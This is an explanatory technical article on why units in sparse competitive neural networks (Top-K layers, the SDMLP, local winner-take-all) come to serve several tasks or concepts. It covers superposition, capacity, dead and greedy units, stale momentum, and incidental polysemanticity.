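# Polysemantic units in sparse competitive networks: why units are shared between tasks, how entropy detects it, and what it means for interpretation

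## What polysemantic units and sparse competitive networks are

A polysemantic unit is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a unit in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Language models also contain such units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Polysemantic units make it hard to explain a network one unit at a time, because a strong response from the unit does not show which of these things is in the input.

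In a sparse competitive network, the units of a layer compete for each input and only the most strongly driven stay active. Many units end up serving several tasks, classes or concepts, although competition might be expected to produce specialists, since a unit that is silent on most inputs could respond to only one kind of input.

### Units, activations and features

A neural network is a stack of layers, each containing many units. A unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Most units in this literature are neurons of this kind. Some are latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from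 its own latents, only a few of which are active for any input.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "frog" or "past tense". A unit that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, sets a stricter test for polysemanticity. The activation must be large for two distinct concepts, and changing it must change the network's behaviour with respect to both. (The survey uses "concept" for the property and "feature" for whatever structure in the activations carries it.) The second condition rules out a unit whose response to either concept has no effect on the rest of the network.

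Nobody has a list of a real network's features, so researchers judge whether a unit is polysemantic from indirect evidence, such as the inputs that activate it most. That judgment depends on the choice of categories. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit for cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, add that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that is visible only once one understands the computation behind them, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

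Whether a unit seems polysemantic can also depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a unit in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit responds to two unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure covers only single occasions, so a unit could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

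Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic units are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic examples. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He notes that these estimates depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

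### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Polysemanticity is a property observed in individual units. One explanation for it is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The activations of a layer with 512 units can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A feature corresponds to a direction in that space, a fixed pattern across the units that grows stronger as the feature does. At most 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading off one feature also picks up a little of others.

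Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ each be 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let a single unit hold h = f₁ − f₂, which can be negative. A readout that interprets a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second is right whenever at most one feature is present. It fails when both are present, because h is then 0. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. The unit can therefore represent two rare features with few errors, and it is polysemantic because of superposition.

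However, a layer can have polysemantic units without any superposition. Suppose two units store one feature each, f₁ and f₂. Rotating the coordinates by 45° makes one unit hold f₁ + f₂ and the other f₁ − f₂, up to a constant factor. Both units now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles, and adding or subtracting the two activations recovers the features exactly. Mixing features this way may even be useful to a network. The product of two numbers x and y equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, so a layer of simple units can approximate multiplication by working on the sum and the difference. A unit that works on the sum will fire when either number is large.

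A layer's activation function acts on each unit separately, which makes the unit axes special, so features tend to align with them. Barez and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. This tendency is weak when features are rare, because misalignment is harmful mainly on the few inputs where two features occur together.

A network may also represent information in a form that no single direction captures. For example, a unit's moderate activation might stand for one thing and its strong activation for another. Such a unit would look polysemantic even if the layer had plenty of room to spare. Or the network may have no features at all. Ten on-off units can label 1,024 memorised items with binary numbers, and each unit is then on for half of the items, which need not have anything in common. Constructions like this come from proofs about what networks could store in principle,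 and training seems unlikely to produce them in anything like pure form.

Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. The distinction still matters in practice, because a suitable rotation completely undoes a rotated code, but no rotation can separate more features than there are dimensions. This is why researchers who believe in superposition train sparse autoencoders with many more latents than the layer has units.

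### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have a related term, mixed selectivity. In *Mixed selectivity* (2024), Tye, Miller and colleagues apply it to neurons that respond to several statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if the response is a weighted sum of the variables, and nonlinear otherwise. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022), Dang, Li and colleagues compared two areas of the macaque brain whose neurons respond differently to the same stimulus depending on the animal's task.

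Nonlinear mixing lets a weighted sum of neurons' responses separate cases it otherwise could not. Let a and b be two variables with values 0 or 1, such as which of two pictures a monkey sees and which of two tasks it is performing. Neurons that respond to a, to b or to a + b place the four combinations in a plane, and no straight line in that plane separates the cases where exactly one variable is 1 from the others. A neuron that responds to the product ab adds a dimension to the population's activity, and the weighted sum a + b − 2ab is then 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak, Warden and colleagues (2013) found that recorded prefrontal neurons reached the highest possible estimated dimension once resampling had enlarged the population, while a simulated population of unmixed neurons stayed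 below it.

The cat-and-car unit is a different case. A picture and a task are both present on every trial, and the brain may need to combine them. Cat faces and car fronts are each absent from most images, and no obvious computation requires both. Mixed selectivity concerns the dimension of activity across task conditions, whereas superposition concerns how many features one can recover from a layer of fixed width. Some work uses the terms more loosely. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), for example, describes mixed selectivity in both artificial and biological systems and takes it as a reason to suspect superposition in both.

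### Three things called sparse

"Sparse" has at least three meanings in the study of neural networks. In Bricken (2025), *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, it means that only a small fraction of neurons are active at any time. This sparsity of activity defines a sparse competitive network, whose weights may all be nonzero.

Weight sparsity means that most connections between units have zero weight. Each unit then receives signals from only a few others, but many units can still be active on the same input.

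The last meaning applies to mixture-of-experts models, large networks in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many separate blocks of units, called experts. Few experts are active for each token, but every unit within a chosen expert may be active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes an experiment by Tigges and colleagues on one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The chosen experts hold 4,096 units for each token, and keeping only the strongest 320 raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. This sparsity among units is separate from the sparsity among experts that the router creates. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the apparent selectivity of expert units came from which tokens the router sent them.

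### Competition between units

The idea of letting units compete goes back to competitive learning, which David Rumelhart and David Zipser described in an influential 1985 paper. The units start out alike except for their random weights, and each has a limit on the total strength of its weights. For every input, the unit whose weights match it best wins and the others stay inactive. Only the winner learns, by shifting weight towards the connections that carried a strong signal and away from the rest. This makes it more likely to win again on similar inputs and less likely to win on different ones. After many inputs, each unit has settled near the centre of a cluster of similar examples and detects that cluster, even though the network was given no cluster labels.

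Current networks usually allow more than one winner. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) built a network in which only the k most active units in a layer stay on for each input, a rule called Top-K. They expect the winners to specialise towards the inputs for which they stay on, so that groups of units form small subnetworks for different kinds of input.

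### Tasks, classes and concepts

They want specialists for continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another and has to stay good at all of them. Ordinary networks do badly at this because training on a new task changes weights that an old task relied on, and performance on the old task collapses. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Bricken and colleagues measured it by splitting the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into five tasks of two classes each and training on one task at a time. At test the network had to choose among all ten classes, which is harder than choosing between the two classes of the current task. An ordinary network with 10,000 hidden units finished with an accuracy of 0.21, about what it would score by classifying only the last two classes correctly. Their competitive network reached 0.71, and a network trained on all the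 classes together reached 0.93.

A class is a label in the data, such as "dog". A task is a part of the training that the experimenter marks off, here a pair of classes. A concept is something the network may learn, such as fur, whether or not a label exists for it. A shared unit is active for more than one task, class or concept, whether or not they are related, so sharing is broader than polysemanticity.

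A unit can be shared at one of these levels and not at another. Suppose a unit is active only for dogs and birds. If dogs and birds belong to the same task, two classes share the unit but no two tasks do. Bricken and colleagues divided the classes into tasks at random in five different ways, and under a division that puts dogs and birds in separate tasks, the same unit counts as shared between tasks. A unit for fur would be active for cats, dogs and horses, perhaps in three different tasks, but it would still be monosemantic because it responds to one concept. A unit active only for trucks would be polysemantic if it responded to wheels in some pictures and to painted lettering in others. Sharing between tasks matters for forgetting, because training on a new task can overwrite what the unit learned for an old one, while sharing between concepts matters for interpreting the network.

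In a sparse competitive network, each input activates only a few units, and only those units learn from it. This should help units specialise. Yet *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that units were still polysemantic, responding to unrelated inputs, even in language models trained so that only one unit was active at a time. Superposition, which represents features as overlapping directions, is impossible with a single active unit, so the polysemanticity in these models must have another cause.

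## How competition decides which units learn from an input

The SDMLP, a continual-learning network from Bricken and colleagues, has a single layer of competing units, which makes the link between winning and learning simple to show. Its name combines "MLP", the usual abbreviation for a plain layered network, with Sparse Distributed Memory, a model of memory from the 1980s. Sparse Distributed Memory places units at fixed random points in the space of possible inputs. It stores a pattern by adding it to every unit within a set distance, and responds to a query by summing the contents of the units near the query. Real data fill only a small part of the space, so many fixed units would not be near any data. The SDMLP therefore learns where to place its units, and activates a fixed number of the units nearest the input, however far away they are.

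### One pass through a Top-K layer

In the main experiments, a separate, frozen image network converts each picture into a vector of 256 numbers, which the SDMLP rescales to length 1 to give its input x. Each of the SDMLP's 1,000 or 10,000 units has a vector of input weights w, also of length 1. The unit's score is the weighted sum of its inputs, or the dot product w·x. Because both vectors have length 1, the score equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the weights point in the same direction as the input and 0 when the two are at right angles.

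The k units with the highest scores win (k is usually 10), and every other unit outputs zero. Each winner has one output weight per class and multiplies its activation by each of these weights. The network adds up the results for each class and predicts the class with the largest total.

Training then compares the prediction with the correct label. Let δ be the list of errors, one per class. The error is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for every other class. If v is a winner's list of output weights, the gradient for its input weights is (v·δ)x. A small change to a loser's weights leaves its output at zero, so its gradient is zero and it learns nothing from this input.

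Training moves weights against the gradient, so a winner's input weights move towards x when v·δ is negative. This happens when its output weight for the correct class exceeds the average of its output weights, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If its output weights favour a wrong class, its input weights can move away from x. After each step, the SDMLP sets any negative weights to zero and rescales the input weights to length 1. If a winner scored 0.6 and the step adds 0.1x to its input weights, its score for the same input rises to 0.7/√1.13, or about 0.66, so the unit is more likely to win similar inputs later.

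In classic competitive learning, which uses no labels, Mozer has the winner's weights change by ε(x − w), so each win moves them a fraction ε of the way to the input. The SDMLP's winners follow the data similarly, but the labels also influence where their weights settle.

### Masking and subtracting

Networks commonly turn scores into activations in one of two ways. Suppose four units score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and k is 2. Masking keeps the winners' scores and sets the others to zero, which gives (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0). The SDMLP instead subtracts the highest losing score, 0.6, from every score and replaces negative results with zero, which gives (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). The same units win, but the stronger winner is three times as active as the weaker one, rather than about 1.3 times.

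Bricken and colleagues modeled the subtraction on inhibitory neurons in the brain, which dampen the activity of the cells around them. They note that with k = 1 it works like a second-price auction, since the second-highest bid is subtracted from the winner's. The subtracted score depends on the weights of the highest-scoring loser, so a gradient taken through it would reach that unit too. But they describe only the k winners as learning, which amounts to treating the subtracted score as a constant.

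Subtraction makes a winner learn less when many units respond to similar inputs. If the third unit had scored 0.69, the winners' activations would have been only 0.21 and 0.01, and their output weights would have changed less because those changes are proportional to activation. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this keeps a new task from taking over too many units. In their experiments, subtraction preserved earlier tasks better, while masking gave higher accuracy when the network learned a single task. They acknowledge that slower learning alone could account for part of that pattern. They also tried much larger batches, the groups of inputs over which training averages each gradient, to test whether random variation between small batches explained the difference. Subtraction still led to less forgetting.

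### Competition within small groups

Top-K compares every unit in a layer with every other. Local winner-take-all divides the layer into small blocks and compares units only within each block. *Compete to Compute* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2013) used blocks of two, in which the unit with the higher score outputs that score and the other outputs zero. If the four scores above are paired as (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.2), the output is (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0). The unit that scored 0.7 outputs zero even though it scored higher than the winner of the other pair.

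Each input activates half of the units, which is far less sparse than 10 winners among 1,000. But errors still reach only the winners, so learning works the same way. A losing unit can also start to win without any change in its own weights if training lowers its partner's score. A layer of 500 pairs has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of winners, and each set forms a subnetwork that shares units with many others.

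Srivastava and colleagues tested whether these subnetworks protect what a network has already learned. They trained networks on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9. Error on the first group rose from 1.55% to 6.12% with local winner-take-all, from 1.30% to 16.63% with ordinary units that replace negative sums with zero, and from 1.38% to 57.84% with sigmoid units, which are never completely silent. The test was lenient because it measured only damage to the hidden layers. Before measuring the error, they restored the output weights that each network had after training on the first group.

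They also listed the units that were active for at least 90% of each digit's images and compared the lists. The digits 3 and 8 look alike, and their lists had more units in common than the lists for 1 and 2. The lists for all digits overlapped much more before training, so training reduced the sharing of units between digits but did not eliminate it.

Two years later, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, examined how much information lies in the choice of winners alone. For each image they recorded only which units in the last hidden layer were active, as a string of ones and zeros. They then classified test images by finding the images with the most similar strings. For a network with local winner-take-all, this gave 154 errors on 10,000 digits, against 142 for the network's own output. The strings did less well on CIFAR-100, a counterpart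 of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. For a network that used maxout, a related kind of unit, they gave an error of 43.6%, against 34.5% for the full network.

The assignment of inputs to units also settled early. In one run on the digits, a unit switched between active and silent on up to 20% of the images between one pass through the data and the next. Within a few passes, this rate fell below 5%. From then on, training mostly adjusted each subnetwork to inputs it already handled.

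None of this requires units that serve a single class. For example, three classes could activate units 1 and 2, units 2 and 3, and units 1 and 3, respectively. Their strings would all differ, yet every unit would serve two classes.

### Dead units and greedy units

Top-K picks k winning units for each input, but some units, called dead units, may never win for any input. At the start of training, random weights put some units closer to the data than others. If the closer units win every input, the rest receive no gradient and never move closer. Dead units are a further problem in continual learning, because each new task has fewer working units to use and overwrites more of what those units learned before.

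A greedy unit has the opposite problem, because it wins inputs that it matches poorly. For an input of length 1, an unrestricted unit's score is |w| cos θ + b, where |w| is the length of its weights, θ is the angle between its weights and the input, and b is its bias, a constant it adds to every score. With zero bias, a unit with weights of length 5 and a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.5. It beats a unit with weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, which scores 0.9 although it matches the input far better. A large bias has the same effect. A unit with weights of length 1, a cosine of 0.3 and a bias of 0.7 scores 1.0, which also beats 0.9.

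A greedy unit's activity gives little information about what an input contains. Greedy units also create dead ones by taking places among the winners. If k is 10 and the same ten units win every input, no other unit can learn. When Bricken and colleagues removed the SDMLP's limits on length or added biases, a small group of units outcompeted the rest. These units changed with every new task, and the network forgot earlier tasks. A few units can also dominate in less extreme cases. *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2022) cites several earlier studies that observed this in Top-K layers.

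### How the SDMLP keeps its units in use

The SDMLP prevents greedy units by fixing the length of every unit's input weights at 1 and removing the bias. The unit with weights of length 5 then scores 0.3 and loses. Both restrictions are necessary, because a unit with a large bias can beat a better-matched unit even when all weights have the same length. The output layer also has no bias, because training with one raised the totals of the current task's classes for every input, which made the network appear to have forgotten the other classes.

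These restrictions lower accuracy because they keep the units close to the data, whereas an ordinary network can place its weights wherever they best separate the classes. In the experiments with a fixed set of inputs, the SDMLP always learned the initial single task less accurately than an ordinary network of the same size.

Equal lengths do not help a unit that starts far from all the data, so the SDMLP starts with no competition and introduces it gradually during an initial phase of training on a large collection of photographs. In the simpler version, k starts at the number of units in the layer and falls linearly to its target. For a layer of 1,000 units, with a target of 10 and a decline over 100 passes through the data, k is 505 after 50 passes. Early on, every unit learns and can move towards the data, but as k falls, the units must specialise to keep winning.

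Lowering k gradually prevents dead units only if every unit is active when k is large, so the SDMLP allows no negative weights. Its inputs are not negative either, so no score can fall below zero. With negative weights, some units can have negative scores and stay inactive even when k is large enough to include every unit, and lowering k gradually then leaves dead units.

Bricken and colleagues call the full version of the method the GABA switch. GABA is a chemical that inhibits mature neurons but excites young ones. In the network, each unit has its own factor λ, which rises from −1 to 1 as the unit accumulates activations, and the layer subtracts λ times the best losing score from the unit's score. In the earlier example, the best losing score was 0.6 and one unit scored 0.2. That unit's activation is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 when it is new, 0.2 halfway through the switch, and 0 at the end. Because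 the method adds activity to young units, it also works when weights can be negative. With nonnegative weights, the simpler version performed equally well.

In both versions, some units die if the learning rate, which scales each weight change, is too low for them to reach the data before competition begins. For inputs from the frozen image network, spreading the switch over 250,000 activations per unit left no dead units. For raw pixels, Bricken and colleagues used 5,000,000 but did not look for the smallest number that would work. When they trained the image network together with the SDMLP, many units died, probably because the inputs kept changing while the units were still adjusting to them. If weights must be nonnegative, training can also set all of a unit's weights to zero.

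Gradual sparsification also helps when the weights are sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that these models are substantially easier to train if they start with dense weights and connections are removed over a long stretch of training.

### Stale momentum

Some units die long after competition begins. Bricken and colleagues traced many of these deaths to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Optimisers often follow a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. A typical rule is m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, where g is the current gradient and m is the average. When a unit stops winning, g is zero but m is not, so its weights keep moving in an old direction. These steps are 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on times the size of the last step the unit took while winning, and they add up to nine times that size. Bricken and colleagues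 called this the stale momentum problem.

Two popular optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, add a second difficulty. They divide each step by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients. RMSProp updates it as v ← 0.99v + 0.01g², where g is the current gradient. With a steady gradient, v equals g² and the step is 1 before scaling by the learning rate. But if the unit is inactive for many hundreds of batches, v shrinks towards zero. The next gradient then makes v about 0.01g², so the step is g/(0.1g) = 10, ten times its usual size. In a small simulation with gradients of 0.2, Bricken and colleagues found steps of up to 10 for RMSProp (50 times the gradient) and 1 for Adam (5 times).

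A comparison of optimisers suggests that these jumps do more harm than the drift. In training on raw pixels, many units died under RMSProp, which leaves silent units where they are, but none died under plain gradient descent with momentum, which moves them. A unit that jumps far from the data may never win again, and unless it wins, it gets no gradient to bring it back. The SDMLP's remedy is gradient descent without momentum for continual learning. Bricken and colleagues recommend keeping momentum in the initial phase, because the exact learning rate then matters less.

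How long units stay silent depends on the size of the layer and on the data. Everett and Paquette (2026), in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions*, give the chance that a batch of B inputs contains a feature as 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ, where p is the chance that one input contains it. The same formula roughly estimates how often a Top-K unit is active in a batch, with p as the chance that the unit wins an input. With 10 winners among 1,000 units, an average unit wins 1% of inputs and is active in about 72% of batches of 128. With 10 winners among 10,000 units, it is active in about 12%. A unit that specialises in a class absent from the current task may be silent for the whole task, so the units that matter most for retaining old tasks are also the most exposed to stale momentum.

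Everett and Paquette's analysis shows that momentum is not always harmful when gradients are sparse. In their models, the outcome depends on ηp/(1 − β), where η is the learning rate and β is the share of the average that survives each step (0.9 in the rule above). Momentum does not visibly differ from plain gradient descent when this ratio is very small, but it makes the weights overshoot and oscillate when the ratio is very large. However, the data alone determine p in these models, so drift cannot stop a weight from receiving future gradients. In a Top-K layer, a unit dies when its weights drift so far that they no longer receive gradients.

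Another possible remedy is an optimiser that leaves both a silent unit's weights and its running averages unchanged. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) uses one, SparseAdam, for sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues expected large jumps to remain with such an optimiser but did not test it. The arithmetic above gives some reason to doubt this, because if v does not shrink while the unit is silent, the first step afterwards should be close to its usual size, although it may still follow an outdated direction.

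### Dropping frequent winners between tasks

Even a layer without dead or greedy units may use the same winners for one task after another. To counter this, Abbasi and colleagues use heterogeneous dropout. Instead of switching off units at random during training, as ordinary dropout does, it mostly switches off those that won often in earlier tasks. If a unit has won b times and the most frequent winner in its layer has won b_max times, the unit stays available with probability exp(−αb/b_max). With α = 3, the most frequent winner is available 5% of the time and a unit with half as many wins is available 22% of the time, while a unit that has never won is always available. The method should therefore also give dead units a chance to learn. Unlike the SDMLP, it requires information about when one task ends and the next begins.

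Abbasi and colleagues consider dominant units useful within a single task. They combine Top-K with gradient projection memory, a method that restricts weight changes to directions that barely affect the network's responses on earlier tasks. If a task uses few units, more of these directions remain free for later tasks. Dominance is a problem only when the same units dominate every task, which the dropout is meant to prevent. In a test with two tasks, a larger α reduced the overlap between the tasks' patterns of active units.

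They then trained networks on 50 tasks, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different order. Gradient projection memory alone reached an average accuracy of 36.6%. Adding Top-K raised this to 55.0%, and adding heterogeneous dropout to both raised it to 61.1%. Using ordinary dropout instead of heterogeneous dropout gave 52.9%, so the gain came from choosing which units to switch off. Without Top-K, heterogeneous dropout lowered accuracy to 28.3%.

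The results on photographs were less favourable to Top-K. On five tasks made from CIFAR-100, heterogeneous dropout reached 32.1% alone and 29.8% with Top-K, although the combination forgot less. On a synthetic problem in which neighbouring tasks were very similar, heterogeneous dropout brought no improvement. Abbasi and colleagues switched it off there so that later tasks could reuse what the network had learned from earlier ones.

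## Why units are shared even when competition works

Features can share a unit even when competition works and every input goes to the units that match it best. A layer may have more features to represent than it has units. Two features may also start training with the same best-matching unit by chance, or two tasks may need the same step of computation. Greedy units also respond to many kinds of input, but they do so because competition has failed and they win inputs that other units match better. A unit's responses can look much the same in all these cases, so other evidence is needed to tell them apart.

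### More features than units

A layer with fewer units than features must leave some features out or let some share units. To see which features share, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data whose features they knew in advance (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (0) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of biases. The loss is the sum of the features' squared reconstruction errors, each multiplied by that feature's importance.

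One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was present in every input, the network represented the five most important features at right angles to each other and dropped the other fifteen. When features were rarer, it stored more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first, followed by the more important ones as features became rarer still.

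Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Representing another feature lowers the loss, but interference, the overlap between directions, raises it. Without the ReLU, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss overall. The ReLU changes this by removing some interference. If two features have opposite directions and only one is present, it gives the other a negative score, which the ReLU turns into zero, the correct answer.

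The earlier example of a single unit that stores h = f₁ − f₂ shows why rare features can share a unit with little error. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the unit stores only f₁, the network is wrong about f₂ whenever f₂ is present, so its error is p. If the features share the unit, the network misses both only when they occur together, so its error is 2p². As Shi and colleagues point out, sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. For p = 0.01, the error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with it.

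Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features get a dimension to themselves. They define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it takes up. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each, provided that they overlap with nothing else. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions.

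When the loss is at its minimum, moving capacity from one feature to another can't reduce it. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount once it has that dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

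Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², with too few units. The features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum measures how far each feature's contribution is from its correct size. The second measures false contributions from pairs of features whose directions overlap. Here k is the average of xᵢ⁴, known as the kurtosis, not the number of winners. It is large for a feature that is usually 0 and occasionally far from it. Rarer features have a larger k, which gives the first sum more weight, so overlap matters less by comparison.

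If k is 3 or less, features never share dimensions. The most important features get one each and the rest get none. If k is above 3, features share when their importance is between 2t/(k − 1) and t, where t is a threshold that depends on the number of dimensions. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and four features, with importances 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. If each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, with values spread evenly around 0, k is 18 and the best capacities are 1, 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The most important feature has its own dimension, the middle two share the other, and the last gets none. If the same features were present in at least 60% of the inputs, k would be at most 3 and the capacities would be 1, 1, 0 and 0.

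These results concern directions, which need not line up with units. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which encourages features to align with units. They used ten features and five units, and for each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each unit represented one feature. As features became rarer, some units came to represent a few features and then more, while others in the same network still represented only one. A weakness of this test is that the network is trained only to copy its input, which doesn't require a hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has biases, training shifts the units into a range where the ReLU has no effect.

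Scarcity also influences which features share a unit. In networks with two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features that always occurred together tended to get directions at right angles, while features that never occurred together tended to overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of two subjects that could share dimensions because hardly any text is about both. Scarcity therefore tends to produce units whose features are unrelated, which are the hardest kind to interpret.

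In a Top-K layer with several winners, features can share units and still activate different sets of winners, so the rest of the network can distinguish them. With one winner, the layer outputs only which unit won and how active it is. If there are more kinds of input than units, some unit must win for at least two of them, and the rest of the network may be unable to distinguish those inputs. This may be one reason units remained polysemantic in language models with a single active unit.

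The number of features present at once also limits sharing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves results for a readout like the one in the toy models, with features that are either present or absent. With d units and n features, the readout can identify the features in almost all random inputs if the number present is at most of the order of d/log n. It can succeed on every possible input only if that number is at most of the order of √d, even when the feature directions are very evenly spread. Rarity therefore helps a network store more features than it has units, but the readout can still fail when an input contains too many features at once.

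Noise can reduce the number of features that a network's units can store. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated that an ideal code needs about 1 − S dimensions per feature, where S is the fraction of inputs in which the feature is absent. A feature present in 5% of inputs therefore needs about a twentieth of a dimension. The calculation matched the toy models fairly well. But under dropout, a feature stored in a single unit disappears whenever that unit is off. Spreading each feature over several units protects it, but increases overlap and lowers capacity.

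We can attribute sharing to scarcity in a trained network only if its feature directions overlap and a single readout can recover more features than the layer has dimensions. A list of what activates a unit doesn't establish either condition. Both are easy to check in the toy models because the features are known.

### Features that start with the same winner

Features can also share units when a layer has enough units for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. Because the initial weights are random, each feature starts out slightly better matched to some units than to others, and training strengthens the best match. If the same unit is the best match for dogs and for airplanes, it may end up representing both while other units stay unused.

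*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on this work, describes the mechanism in a small network that reconstructs its input. The network has n features and m units, with m ≥ n, and every training input contains exactly one feature. Feature i has a list of weights Wᵢ, one per unit, and the network uses the same weights to store the feature and to read it back. When feature i is present, the units' activations equal its weights, and the output for feature j is ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ). The ReLU applies only to the outputs, so the units' activations can be negative.

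Perfect reconstruction requires every Wᵢ to have length 1 and no two of them to have a positive dot product. One solution gives every feature its own unit. In another, two features share a unit, with weights of 1 and −1. Their dot product is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so one feature never produces output for the other. Both solutions have the same loss, so which one the network reaches depends only on the course of training.

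Training also adds an L1 penalty to the loss, which is λ times the sum of the absolute activations. Leaving out constant factors, the weights of feature i then change at the rate

(1 − |Wᵢ|²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ).

Each term exerts a force on the weights. The "feature benefit" in the first term stretches Wᵢ towards a length of 1. The interference in the second pushes Wᵢ away from other features that point in a similar direction. The penalty in the third pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, whatever the weight's size.

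The penalty makes the units compete for each feature, although the network has no Top-K rule. The force that increases a weight is proportional to the weight's size, while the pull of the penalty is constant, so weights above λ/(1 − |Wᵢ|²) grow and weights below it shrink. If λ is 0.02 and |Wᵢ|² is 0.8, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. When |Wᵢ|² reaches 0.9, the threshold is 0.2, and the weight of 0.15 starts to shrink too. The rising threshold eliminates weights until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start. Without the penalty, the solution could be rotated without changing the loss, and every unit would have some weight for every feature, so it would make little sense to ask which features a particular unit represents.

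Two features collide when they have the same initial best match, meaning that both have their largest weight on the same unit. Because all m units are equally likely to be a feature's best match, the chance that a given pair collides is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m). For 256 features and 4,096 units, this is 32,640/4,096, or about 8, even though there are 16 units for every feature.

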